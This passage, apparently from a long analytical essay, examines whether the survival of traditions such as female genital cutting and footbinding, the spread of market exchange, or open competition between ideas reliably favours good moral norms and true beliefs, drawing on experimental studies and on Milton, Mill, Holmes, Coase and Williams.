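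In *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues modelled the theory as a simple game. A family gains *b* from a successful marriage and loses *c* by cutting a daughter, and a marriage succeeds only between families with the same practice. If a share *x* of families cut, a family that cuts can expect *xb* − *c*, and one that doesn't can expect (1 − *x*)*b*. These are equal when *x* = (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*). If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, the tipping point is 60 per cent. Every family does better by cutting when the rate is above the tipping point and by stopping when it is below, so communities should end up with cutting rates near 0 or 100 per cent.

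The researchers looked for this pattern among about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may misreport cutting in surveys, which distorts the results to an unknown extent, so the team looked for henna instead. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she undergoes cutting, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked each girl whether and when she had been "purified", the local word for cutting. One community had a cutting rate of 100 per cent. Rates in the other 44 were spread between zero and 100 per cent, with no gap where a tipping point should have been.

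A community might still contain two separate marriage pools, one in which families cut their daughters and one in which they don't. To check this, Efferson and colleagues gave 2,260 adults a test of how readily they associated cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two opposing norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one. Families who cut seem to live alongside families who don't.

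This is strong evidence against the simple version of the convention theory in Gezira. It bears less on footbinding, or on places where nearly every family cuts. Older surveys that Mackie cites found that 99 per cent of women in the parts of Sudan that practise cutting had been cut, so the 2013 data may have been collected partway through a decline. But the theory doesn't predict a gradual decline, one household at a time, either. Cutting still matters to some families when they consider a marriage, since every community had families who said they would refuse a match over it.

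The two explanations call for different campaigns. If families are stuck in a convention, reformers should get enough of them to stop together, in public, and the others will follow. If many families have their own reasons, such as beliefs about purity or religion, a public declaration may only gather those who were ready to stop anyway, as Sonja Vogt warned in a University of Zurich summary. Reformers would then have to change people's minds.

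In *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr describe an attempt to do this with feature-length films in which members of a Sudanese family argue about whether to continue cutting. In an experiment with 7,729 people in 122 communities, the film that covered both personal values and marriage prospects improved attitudes to uncut girls a week later, compared with a film that left the argument out. The improvement was about 0.11 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the experiment did not measure cutting itself. Public declarations may still work, since Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar that the Gezira study had not tested any interventions.

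Neither explanation gives much reason to trust a custom because it has survived. A convention can persist even if most of the people who follow it would vote to end it. If parents do have their own reasons for cutting, the practice's survival reflects their views but not the girls' experience.

### Rules that work by hurting someone

Models of cultural evolution mostly assume that people choose whom to copy. In *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, Cofnas (2018) examines how coercion and authority also spread norms. In 1492 the Spanish monarchs ordered the country's Jews to convert, leave or face execution. More than two thirds of those who had not already converted became Catholic, at least in name, so the number of Catholics in Spain rose for reasons unrelated to the religion's merits. Authority can have a similar effect without threats, because people who accept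 a leader's right to command may adopt whatever norms the leader announces.

Power also affects how we should interpret the experiments that make competition between groups look benign. In one, by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, players chose each round between a group that allowed punishment and one that didn't. Most began in the group without punishment, where free riding soon took over, but ended up in the other, where nearly everyone cooperated and earned more. Henrich called this an experimental demonstration of cultural group selection.

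Cofnas objects that these players could leave whenever they liked and punish anyone. In real life, the weak can rarely punish the strong, and moving to another group may be impossible. The players also couldn't talk to each other, so the experiment could not show whether they would have chosen the better institution by agreement. In a related experiment by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, two groups that could discuss the rules before playing quickly agreed on a plan and a system of fines and achieved about 95 per cent of the possible gains.

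Gürerk's experiment turned out well because participants could leave and could punish one another. A slave can do neither, so slavery can persist for as long as it is profitable for the people who enforce it. The slave trade in north-east Africa, which Mackie links to the spread of infibulation, also shows that decency within a group can coexist with cruelty to outsiders. Islam forbade the enslavement of Muslims, so as nearby peoples converted, raiders went further away for captives. In the nineteenth century, traders shipped almost half a million people through the Red Sea. The prohibition was a moral restraint that protected many people, but it gave raiders no reason to spare non-Muslims.

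Conquest spreads the conquerors' norms along with their rule. Chudek and colleagues give the example of the Nuer, a people in what is now South Sudan, who expanded at the expense of their neighbours, the Dinka. Differing beliefs about bride-price fuelled the expansion, and the Nuer's way of organising kin groups gave them the decisive advantage. Chudek and colleagues also cite Jared Diamond's account of European expansion after 1500 as group selection on a global scale. Neither expansion is evidence that the Nuer had better ideas about marriage or that the Europeans had better ideas about justice. In the terms of Price's equation, such norms have high fitness whether or not they are good.

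Power doesn't always make norms worse. Cofnas believes early foragers who joined forces against bullies used their power for the common good, but this depended on no man being strong enough to defy the rest. Once people settled down and stored food, their societies became more hierarchical than those of chimpanzees, and elites could establish rules that mainly benefited themselves. The trading societies whose rules Hayek admired came after that change.

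### Replies on behalf of tradition

Competition between groups probably removes some rules that weaken the groups that hold them, so a defender of tradition can argue that the worst rules eventually disappear. But this process is slow. Estimates from New Guinea, which Chudek and colleagues cite, suggest that selection by conquest takes 500 to 1,000 years, and footbinding lasted that long in one of the richest societies in the world. Imitation is faster, and it may deserve some credit for ending footbinding, because the Chinese reformers stressed that no other country bound girls' feet and that China was losing face. The defender's argument therefore partly works for footbinding, but raiding and conquest count against it, because competition between groups rewards them.

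Reformers often misunderstand the customs they want to change, as Hayek's followers would expect. The Manchu bans failed, and when the British tried to prohibit genital cutting in Kenya, Jomo Kenyatta used the attempt to rally nationalists. Agencies paid for public declarations before anyone had clear data showing that cutting was a convention. These are good reasons to find out what a custom does before attacking it. But the people who follow a custom can misunderstand it too. In Sudan, educated men and women each blamed the other sex for the continued practice of resewing women after childbirth. Knowing what a custom does may also help people end it. The Chinese pledge was well designed because the people who wrote it realised that parents were worried about marriage.

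The complaint about hindsight is stronger. A list of customs that nearly everybody now condemns doesn't show how often traditions go wrong. It leaves out thousands of dull, useful customs, but also harmful ones that we have yet to recognise, so the bias could run in either direction. Still, a few clear cases are enough to refute the idea that survival by itself shows a rule to be good. Abbink and colleagues also fixed the payoffs in advance, so nobody needed hindsight to see that contributing was a mistake.

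People also objected to footbinding while it was still practiced. In 1865 the missionary Justus Doolittle reported that some Chinese people thought it useless but felt they had to conform so that their daughters could marry. Prominent Chinese writers condemned it throughout the nineteenth century. The same issue arises in the history of abolition, but at least the enslaved knew at the time that something was wrong with slavery.

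### When to trust a tradition less

These cases suggest that when a tradition's merits are in doubt, one thing to check is whether the people it may harm can object or leave, like an apprentice who is free to choose another master. A six-year-old girl can do neither, so we can learn almost nothing from the custom's survival about how it affects her. We need other evidence, such as medical records or what women say about it later. Her lack of choice doesn't prove that the custom is bad, since parents also have small children vaccinated without asking them.

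Punishment of dissent is another warning sign because it makes agreement hard to interpret. Every society punishes theft, but most people would probably still support the rule against it if they could speak freely. The Somali students' answers were informative because many of the students rejected in principle what they intended to do in practice. An anonymous survey like this can reveal more about support for a custom than centuries of public obedience.

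A tradition also deserves less trust if the conditions that once made it useful have gone. It is often hard to tell whether this has happened, because people disagree about what an old custom was for, and it may have gained new uses. Mackie argues that footbinding had outlived its original purpose by centuries, while Gates argues that it remained useful to many families until factory cloth arrived, because girls who could hardly walk could still spin.

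## Whether market exchange improves moral norms or erodes them

A customer who dislikes one merchant can usually go to another, so markets often provide the freedom to leave that girls with bound feet lacked. This gives merchants a reason to treat customers well. People have long disagreed about whether trading also makes people better in other ways, and *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (Hirschman, 1982) traces both sides of the dispute.

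In the mid-eighteenth century, the conventional view was that commerce civilised people. Montesquieu wrote that it softens barbaric ways. Samuel Ricard was one of the few to explain how, in a popular handbook on commerce. A trader needs other people's confidence, so even a haughty one learns to be honest and polite, or at least to seem so, for fear of losing credit. Hirschman notes that this means accepting some hypocrisy. The sociologist Georg Simmel later added that competitors have to study their customers closely, and sometimes work out what customers want before the customers do.

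This view lost its appeal during the Industrial Revolution. European trade had long brought violence to Africa, Asia and America, but now upheaval reached Europe too. Critics came to think that capitalism was using up moral habits that predated it. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch argued that markets depend on truthfulness, trust and restraint, which came largely from religion and older communities, and that pursuing individual advantage weakens these virtues.

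Hirschman found both sides vague about how markets change people. Ricard's answer relies on reputation and the habits people form when they deal with strangers. The critics need a mechanism too, and two candidates are obvious. People may feel less responsible for selling something harmful because they can say that somebody else would have sold it. And a firm that spends money on behaving decently may lose business to one that doesn't.

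Hirschman also thought economists who admire markets would struggle to claim the full benefits of both social ties and efficiency for the same market. Trade creates ties when the same people bargain repeatedly, as in a village shop, but the standard proof that markets are efficient assumes many anonymous buyers and sellers who never need to know each other.

### Fairness towards strangers

The best-known evidence for the civilising view comes from *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010). Henrich and colleagues ran experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations and measured market integration by the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. That share ranged from zero among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, to 100% in Accra and Missouri.

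The participants played three games for about a day's local wage. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of the money to give to an anonymous second player. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the third game, an onlooker can pay to punish the first player, who then loses three times what the onlooker spent.

After allowing for religion, income, education and several other differences, members of communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their food offered about 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the money, depending on the game. The effect was largest in the Dictator Game, where going from buying none of its food to buying all of it would add about 17 points to a community's offers. Average offers in that game ranged from 26 to 47 per cent, and their correlation with market integration was 0.72. There were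 exceptions, such as the Au of Papua New Guinea, who bought about 1 per cent of their food but still made fairly high offers.

Nobody can punish a stingy player in the Dictator Game, and the recipient never learns who that player was. Concern for reputation therefore can't directly explain why people in market societies make higher offers, and Henrich and colleagues think these people have internalised a norm of fairness to strangers. Low offers elsewhere do not show that people there are selfish. The researchers used cash and anonymity so that players would apply their rules for dealing with outsiders, and people who are guarded with outsiders may be very generous to their relatives.

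The correlation also doesn't establish what causes what. Trading may teach people to be fair, traders may prefer to visit places where people are already fair, or something else, such as a good court, may encourage both trade and fairness. Henrich and colleagues expect that markets and norms developed together, and mention conquest as one way successful norms spread. If much of that spread came through conquest, the correlation would be little evidence that anyone had recognised that fairness was a good idea.

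A study of 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), compared people within the same village. Those who took part in the market behaved better towards anonymous strangers than those who didn't. Non-participants favoured their fellow villagers. Differences between villages can't explain this result, but people who are already comfortable with strangers may be more likely to choose market work.

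Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for a causal effect of market exposure on morality in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. Enke counted how many of 30 market concepts, such as "trade", "money" and "profit", appeared in each society's tales, and made similar counts for moral ideas. A society one standard deviation higher on the market index scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on helpful behaviour, 0.41 on trust, 0.40 on universalism and 0.44 on moral emotions such as guilt. The link also appeared when Enke compared only societies less than 100 kilometres apart. General modernisation doesn't seem to explain it, since tales with more references to schools and teachers were less universalist.

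Enke used geography to separate cause from effect. Societies near old trade routes traded more, as did those in ecologically varied areas, where neighbours had different goods to exchange. Few societies can have settled there because of their morals, so trade is a plausible reason if their tales are also more universalist. The results held up with either measure. But trade routes may also have spread religions, and in the 2010 games, followers of Islam or Christianity made higher offers on average, although Henrich and colleagues treat that finding as tentative. Enke also calls the causal evidence tentative, and it probably deserves some weight but not much.

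Enke's measures are also ambiguous. Word counts leave out context, so a tale in which a man betrays his friend's trust can count the same as one in which he keeps it. The universalism index compares words such as "justice" and "tolerance" with words such as "family" and "homeland", so a society can score higher because its stories mention families less. Many people would call a shift from family loyalty to impartial fairness moral progress, but a Confucian might not, and we cannot tell from the index which of them is right.

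### Money or a mouse

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment that seemed to support the critics of markets. Participants in Bonn watched a video of mice suffocating in gas, and then each decided whether one mouse would live or die. The mice they decided about were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died. The researchers bought and looked after any that participants spared.

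Some participants chose between 10 euros and the mouse's life, and 46.0 per cent (57 of 124) took the money. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split 20 euros, knowing that the mouse would die if they agreed. In this version, 72.2 per cent of sellers (26 of 36) were willing to accept 10 euros or less. Legal Planet's *On our reading list market framing and morality* (2013) describes a third version, which put seven buyers and nine sellers in one market. There, 75.9 per cent of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less, and the price of a mouse's life fell sharply.

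Falk's explanation, in the University of Bonn's release *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), is that people in a market can tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." This was partly true in the larger market, where there were only seven buyers and a seller who refused to trade might just have made room for another. According to the release, markets made little difference to decisions about morally neutral goods, which people don't need an excuse to trade.

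In every version, some people held out. According to a passage quoted in the online note *Markets Tempt*, 22.2 per cent of traders in the two-person market never traded, and 27.1 per cent of people deciding alone refused even 50 euros. These figures are fairly close, so the market may have done more to lower the price people would accept than to increase the number who would accept at some price.

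In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) noted that Falk and Szech had compared people who decided alone, once, with people who bargained in a two-person market for ten rounds. Their new experiment, in Zurich, varied the market and the repetition separately. If participants took a share of 20 Swiss francs, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table gives the percentage of participants willing to accept 10 francs or less.

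| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2 | 69.4 |
| Two-person market | 41.8 | 74.5 |

Falk and Szech in effect compared the top left of the table with the bottom right, which differ by 33 percentage points. But repetition accounts for nearly all of the original result. The market made almost no difference in the one-round version, and the five-point gap in the ten-round version could easily be due to chance.

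Part of the effect of repetition arises because both teams classified people by the lowest amount they would accept in any round, so a single lapse in ten rounds was enough to count against them. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median instead, the ten-round figures fell to 57.1 per cent without a market and 56.6 per cent with one, still well above the one-round figures. The averages were stable from round to round, so people did not get steadily worse. About 60 per cent of the people who made ten decisions outside the market changed their price at least once. Of these people, 42.1 per cent would accept 10 francs or less in their most generous round, and 89.5 per cent would in their least generous. They may have felt that a good choice in one round entitled them to a selfish one in another.

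This undermines the claim that Falk and Szech showed that markets erode morals. But it does not test Falk's explanation very well, because in a two-person market either person can save the donation by refusing, so neither can say that someone else would have taken the money anyway. Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that markets might still affect morals in other ways.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

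Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked how much results like these depend on the experimenter's choices. They had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and received 10 pence for each. In the competitive version, they could also win 70 pence by reporting more than a rival, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another design, groups of 25 competed for £10 at a dull computer task and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

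On average, competition worsened moral behaviour by 0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144), which is a small effect. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, the average competitor behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of those who did not compete.

The effect also varied between designs by more than chance would explain. The standard deviation of the true effects was 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect, which suggests that competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen design could plausibly produce anything from a fall of 0.477 to a rise of 0.308. The mouse and leprosy experiments are both single designs, so neither is much evidence about markets in general. Competition is also only one part of a market, and the people who solved puzzles for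 a bonus did not buy or sell anything.

Payment may also change people's sense of which norm applies. Perote-Peña (2025), in *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, reviews older evidence that offering blood donors moderate sums tends to reduce the supply of blood, probably because payment makes it acceptable to think about one's own gain. Perote-Peña believes that Hayek's theory is compatible with this finding, since Hayek never assumed that self-interest was people's main motive. But the finding is awkward for anyone who hopes that markets will collect moral knowledge. If people who gave blood because strangers needed it stop when offered money, the market fails to capture the moral knowledge they were acting on.

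Henrich has written for general readers that both camps in the old dispute are "partly right". Both can be, because reputation protects customers and lenders, who can take their business elsewhere, but not third parties such as mice or distant patients. The laboratory evidence that markets make people care less about these third parties is now weak, but cost pressure can lead people to harm them even if they care as much as before.

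### When restraint costs too much

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that people blame greed for misconduct that competition spreads. One of his examples is child labour. Suppose two workshops each sell 1,000 rugs a month at £22. A rug costs £20 to make with adult weavers and £16 with children. Both owners employ adults and earn £2,000 a month. The first owner thinks child labour is wrong and willingly gives up the extra £4,000 a month he could earn from it. The second owner doesn't object to it, so he hires children and cuts his price to £19, which is less than it costs the first owner to make a rug.

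If buyers care only about price, the first owner has to match the competitor's price. The workshop now loses £1,000 a month with adult weavers, but would earn £3,000 with children. Refusing to employ children still costs £4,000 a month, but the owner now has no income left to live on, so the workshop has to hire children or close.

Suppose it hires them, and further competition brings the price down to £18. Both owners then earn £2,000 a month, as they did at the start. Buyers save £4 on each rug, and children do the weaving. Only one owner had to be greedy for this to happen. First Things' *Does Economic Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* summarizes Shleifer's point that other firms must follow even if the people who run them think it is wrong.

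The outcome changes if enough buyers will pay for restraint. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) call consumers socially responsible if they buy less from a supplier who behaves immorally. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 buyers will pay £22 for a rug made by adults. The first owner can then keep the adult weavers, sell 500 rugs and earn £1,000 a month. But children still make the other 1,500 rugs. Buyers also can't tell who knotted a rug by looking at it, so the second owner may be tempted to lie.

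A law against child labour would raise both workshops' costs by the same amount and bring the price back to about £22. The first owner might welcome it, for much the same reason that Chinese parents welcomed a pledge that let them all stop footbinding at the same time. But the law would have to reach rival workshops abroad, and the children's families might need another source of income. Working these things out and persuading others would take deliberation.

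Shleifer nevertheless suggests that competition may be good for ethical behaviour in the long run, because it promotes growth and people with higher incomes will pay more for ethical conduct. If incomes doubled, perhaps 1,500 of the 2,000 buyers would pay the extra £4, and most rugs would come from adult weavers. This is plausible, but it could take decades, and the children weaving rugs today will be adults by then. It also depends on buyers caring about the victims, since richer people buy more meat as well as more fair-trade coffee.

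### Behaviour, belief and knowledge

The owner who reluctantly hires children has changed his behaviour but not his moral beliefs. Participants in Zurich may have done something similar. Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other people how most people would rate taking 20 francs if it meant the donation would not be made, and 61 expected the answer to be "inappropriate". Many participants took money anyway. Ricard's polite trader shows the opposite change in behaviour, since a merchant can behave better for years without coming to believe that honesty matters for any reason other than business.

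Moral beliefs can change too. Chen and Reinhart, in *Markets and Morality*, randomly assigned workers in several countries to different pay schemes and then asked them about dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. In low-income countries, workers who competed for pay in a tournament became more likely to reject the killing, especially when outsiders were involved. How an employer calculates wages has no bearing on whether they were right to reject it. If the pay scheme changed their minds, it worked like Joyce's belief pill, which causes a belief regardless of whether it is true.

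Trade can also correct factual errors that support moral ones. John Stuart Mill, whom Hirschman quotes, thought it hard to overrate the value of contact with people unlike oneself, which trade provides. A merchant who believes that foreigners are treacherous may find that they pay their debts and worry about their children, and change his mind. This is tracking in the full sense, because he would not have changed his mind if the foreigners really had been treacherous.

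Higher offers in the Dictator Game don't show whether this kind of learning has happened. A better test would be how merchants treat foreigners who have nothing to sell. Merchants who have learned only that some foreigners are reliable customers may go on trading in slaves, whereas learning that foreigners grieve like everyone else gives merchants a reason to object to enslaving them.

Shleifer's long-run argument raises the same issue, since he allows that growth may change what people believe to be ethical. Suppose a country grows richer and its people come to regard child labour as wrong. They may be responding to a real change in the moral situation, because families no longer need a child's wage to avoid hunger. Or child labour may already have been wrong, and they recognized this only when they had enough money to do without it. The case of imported rugs helps distinguish these explanations.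 If the buyers grow rich while the weavers' families stay as poor as before, the work's effects on the children and their alternatives to it remain the same. If the buyers then came to think the work wrong, the change would owe more to their own incomes than to the children's lives, unless they had also learned something about the workshops.

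## Whether open competition between ideas favours the truth

Many defenders of free speech believe that when claims compete, the true ones tend to win. If that holds for moral claims too, nobody needs to organise a society's moral thinking, because open argument will sort the good ideas from the bad. American lawyers call this the marketplace of ideas. They usually trace it to John Milton, John Stuart Mill and the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, although the three said quite different things.

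### Milton, Mill and Holmes

In *Areopagitica* (1644), Milton asked the English Parliament to reconsider a law, passed the year before, that required a licence for anything printed. He expected most licensers to be ignorant or corrupt, and thought that even a good one would approve only what people already believed. He argued that truth did not need such protection, asking "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?"

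This is the most optimistic of the three views, but Milton set limits on it. He thought that deceivers had hacked truth to pieces after the apostles died, and that its friends would not find every piece before Christ's second coming. According to the study guide LitCharts, he also refused to tolerate "popery, and open superstition". And he was describing a direct encounter between truth and falsehood, which a market does not require, because two brands of soap can compete for years without anybody trying both. Schauer, in *Facts and the First Amendment*, finds little evidence that truth usually wins, since false beliefs are notoriously hard to get rid of.

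Two centuries later, Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least 20 times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought truth's one advantage was that people tend to rediscover it until it reappears at a time when nobody can suppress it, which could take centuries.

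Mill does not rely on people being good judges either. He thinks 99 people in 100 cannot judge a matter that isn't self-evident, and that the hundredth is only somewhat better. But he believes people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, as long as others are free to point the mistakes out.

Much of Mill's argument would hold even if the accepted opinion were true. People who never hear their opinion challenged forget the reasons for it, and then forget what it means. His example is Christians who sincerely say that the poor are blessed but would be annoyed if anyone expected them to live accordingly. He thinks each side having part of the truth is more common than one side being entirely right. These arguments don't depend on the best opinion becoming the most popular. Mill concedes that free discussion often makes partisans more partisan, and that it benefits calmer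 bystanders instead. Moore (2023), in *Post-Truth Politics and the Competition of Ideas*, notes that Mill avoided the market metaphor and thought of competition as a way to test arguments against each other.

The comparison of open debate to a market goes back to Holmes's (1919) dissent in the Supreme Court case *Abrams v. United States*. Holmes thought we have no better test of an idea's truth than whether it can "get itself accepted" in competition with other ideas. On a modest reading, true ideas may often lose the competition, but every other test is worse. Holmes called the arrangement an experiment.

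Even on the modest reading, Holmes makes acceptance the test of an idea. Mill did not, and thought most eminent people of every past generation had accepted things that nobody would now defend. If being true just means being accepted, open competition cannot go wrong, but only in the trivial way that a society's norms cannot be wrong under simple relativism. If acceptance is only evidence of truth, the test needs an explanation of why people would accept ideas because they are true, since an idea that people accept because it flatters them would also pass. Holmes gives no such explanation in the passage where he proposes the test.

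### What the customers are buying

The tin market works because buyers want tin, can tell when they have got it, and stop paying traders who fail to deliver. Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, concluded that nothing similar would lead a free market in speech to produce the most true belief, partly because a perfectly competitive market efficiently supplies what people want and will pay for, which may not be the truth. If 700 of a town's 1,000 readers want horoscopes and 300 want astronomy, such a market would supply 700 horoscopes, and economists wouldn't call that a market failure.

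Readers who want the truth must also be able to recognise it. Goldman and Cox point out that someone who buys information may be unable to tell whether it is true even after receiving it. They cite the economist George Akerlof's paper on used cars, which shows why this matters. Suppose readers would pay £5 for a careful report, which costs £4 to produce, and £1 for a careless one, which costs 50p. If half the reports are careful and readers can't tell which, they will pay about £3 for any report. The careful reporters lose money and give up, leaving only careless reports at £1 each, even though every reader wanted careful reports and would have covered their cost.

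Sellers can sometimes escape this problem by building a reputation, since a buyer whose car breaks down learns something about the dealer. Sellers may also reveal the truth because buyers assume the worst of anyone who keeps quiet, such as a grocer who won't say how old the eggs are. But Goldman and Cox note that this works only if buyers can check what the seller tells them and somebody punishes lies. The law often punishes lies about goods. Joo, in *The Worst Test of Truth*, observes that securities and mail fraud laws regulate information more strictly in economic markets than elsewhere, because legislators assumed that markets were bad at identifying the truth. The ordinary market is therefore an odd model for leaving speech unregulated.

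### Who pays for a mistake

Economists usually consider intervening in a market when part of the cost of a product falls on people who neither make nor buy it. Coase (1974), in *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, argued that this problem is severe for ideas. A columnist who persuades a country to fight a disastrous war, for example, may still have a successful career afterwards. To fix the problem, anyone who spread a proposal for reform would have to receive the value of the good it did and pay compensation for the harm, but nobody knows how to arrange this.

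Coase also doubts that the trade in ideas rewards anyone for settling a question. He thinks the public is more interested in the struggle between truth and falsehood than in the truth itself. Writers and speakers depend on controversy for their living, and there is no controversy once everyone accepts the truth.

Sunstein (2008), in *Neither Hayek nor Habermas*, argued that blogs cannot gather dispersed knowledge in Hayek's way because they have no equivalent of the price system. A thousand bloggers may each know something about how a hospital treats its patients, but no number combines their knowledge as the price of tin combines what traders know, and a blogger who is wrong need not lose anything. Sunstein also thought that blogs polarise their readers too much to support the kind of public deliberation that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas had in mind. Blogs now seem dated, but a count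 of readers or likes does not work as a price either, since people can like a post without staking anything on its being right.

### Markets for rationalisations

Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, observes that people often want to believe something for reasons unrelated to its truth, perhaps because it is comforting or shows loyalty to their group. But they cannot simply decide to believe it, so they need reasons that seem good. If many people want the same belief, others can earn money, attention or status by supplying those reasons.

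Competition then improves the product. The most successful suppliers resemble defence lawyers, who select and arrange evidence for a conclusion the client has already chosen. These suppliers don't need to lie, and an obvious lie would be useless to the customer. In research Williams cites, American newspapers with mostly Democratic readers gave more space to scandals involving Republicans, and papers with Republican readers did the reverse. Another study found that a newspaper's slant correlated with the politics of its readers. Once the researchers controlled for audience and location, two papers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two chosen at random.

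Williams calls the theory speculative, and this evidence also fits other explanations. Readers may prefer a paper that agrees with them because they think it is more reliable. Williams answers that partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side, which is hard to explain if they only want the truth. Partisans also support their party just as much after accepting a fact-checker's correction of a claim that favoured it, which suggests that the claim was never the reason for their support. However, almost all the evidence comes from American politics, and most of it concerns facts rather than moral principles.

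Hayek admired how market prices combine scattered information that no central body could gather. If Williams is right, prices in this market do the same, but the information is about what people would like to be true. Prices also rise when a cherished belief is attacked. Suppose a planter in 1840 wants to think that slavery is kind to the enslaved. A powerful abolitionist pamphlet makes him, and thousands like him, keener to read a rebuttal. The more powerful the pamphlet, the more writers can earn by answering it, so more of them write rebuttals.

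On the same theory, people need plausible reasons for their beliefs, so a belief becomes harder to keep as those reasons run out. Williams cites experimental evidence that people give up a cherished opinion once the evidence against it is overwhelming. Open debate can favour the truth by discrediting the reasons for a false belief. The planter's belief, for example, depends partly on a claim about how enslaved people feel, and someone who has escaped slavery can describe those feelings in print. People who cannot leave or punish anyone can sometimes still be heard, which gives open debate an advantage over both custom and trade. Open debate helps hens and future generations only if somebody else argues for them.

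### Why moral claims are harder

Badly prepared nardoo, an Australian fern, makes the person who eats it ill, but someone who wrongly believes that it is fine to keep hens in tiny cages gets cheaper eggs. The main incentive that might make people want the truth is therefore weaker for moral questions.

Moral disputes also lack a point at which everyone learns who was right. Two engineers who disagree about a bridge can bet on whether it will stand for ten years, but a bet on whether eating meat is wrong would have no settlement date. A speaker who is wrong about it can therefore keep a reputation for wisdom indefinitely, as can the speaker's followers. Debate can still expose a contradiction or a false factual premise, but this rarely forces anyone to give up a moral view altogether. Mill thought that in morals and politics three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists in dispelling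 the appearances that favour its rivals. Doing so takes a long time and requires an audience willing to listen to both sides.

A market doesn't ensure that anyone hears opposing arguments. *The Institutional Limits of the Marketplace of Ideas*, an abstract for an academic talk, separates competition in which ideas run in parallel from competition in which they clash. It argues that markets provide only the first and can undercut the second. A reader can subscribe to one magazine for 40 years and never see a serious argument from another. Mill thought that errors harden into prejudices under these conditions.

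### Free debate against censorship

Defenders of open debate can accept nearly all of this, because they need only show that the alternative is worse. Truth on the Market's *The Marketplace of Ideas* (2023) argues that truth often loses in open debate, but that government failure is likely to be much worse than market failure. Goldman and Cox likewise give reasons to distrust the state as a judge of truth, since it often has an interest in the outcome and may not be competent.

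Coase thought people should apply this reasoning equally to the markets for goods and ideas. He saw no fundamental difference between the two, though he did not say that the rules for them should be identical. Intellectuals tend to trust the government to regulate food and housing but not books. He attributed this to self-interest and self-esteem, since ideas are their trade. He argued that if the government is as incompetent at regulating speech as people assume, it should regulate goods less, and that if it is as capable of regulating goods as they assume, there is a strong case for regulating speech more.

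Coase is right to ask for consistency, but he overlooks one difference. A government that mistakenly bans a safe brand of soap leaves chemists free to say it is safe. If it bans an opinion, it may also silence the people who could show that the ban was a mistake. This is Mill's best argument. We can reasonably rely on an opinion that has survived every attempt to refute it, but not on one that has survived because nobody was allowed to try. The argument also applies when the censor claims only that an opinion is harmful, because people can be wrong about that too.

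Mill thought suppressing an opinion was most dangerous when people considered it immoral. The Athenians who executed Socrates for corrupting the young probably believed he was guilty. The emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill considered about as wise and good as a ruler can be, persecuted the Christians because he thought their religion would break up society.

Debate can correct errors, but it can also lead people to abandon true opinions, so it does not necessarily improve opinion overall. Suppose a society holds 100 moral opinions, 80 of which are right. If it successfully bans dissent, it stays at 80. If it allows dissent, suppose that each decade argument corrects 10 per cent of the wrong opinions but overturns 2 per cent of the right ones. In the first decade the society gains 2 right opinions and loses 1.6, and in the long run it settles at about 83. If argument overturned 5 per cent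 of both kinds, the society would gain one right opinion and lose four in the first decade, and the number would eventually fall towards 50. In general, if debate corrects a share *c* of errors and overturns a share *d* of truths each decade, the proportion of right opinions tends towards *c*/(*c* + *d*).

A censor who claims that his society is already above that level would need to know how many of its opinions are right, and he holds those opinions himself. His society would also keep the same opinions whatever the truth was, so its opinions would not track the truth. If good evidence emerged that lobsters feel pain, for example, nobody could use it to challenge the accepted view of lobsters. The comparison also favours the censor because it assumes that he protects right and wrong opinions equally, while real censors also protect themselves.

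There is a good case against letting any authority close a moral question by force, but it gives little reason to believe whatever view is currently winning. Some advocates of free speech now defend it without promising that truth will win. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, has published an argument that the main value of free speech is in showing what people actually think, however mistaken they are. Knowing this would be useful even if debate never changed anyone's mind.

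The case against censorship does not favour unplanned competition over deliberation. An assembly can discuss a question for years without forbidding anyone else to discuss it, so critics of the long reflection would have to show that it would end in censorship. Unplanned competition can also silence people. Mill thought that social stigma suppressed opinions in the England of his day more effectively than the law did, because people "might as well be imprisoned, as excluded from the means of earning their bread". Customers who desert a baker because of his religion can deprive him of his living without any official interfering in the market.

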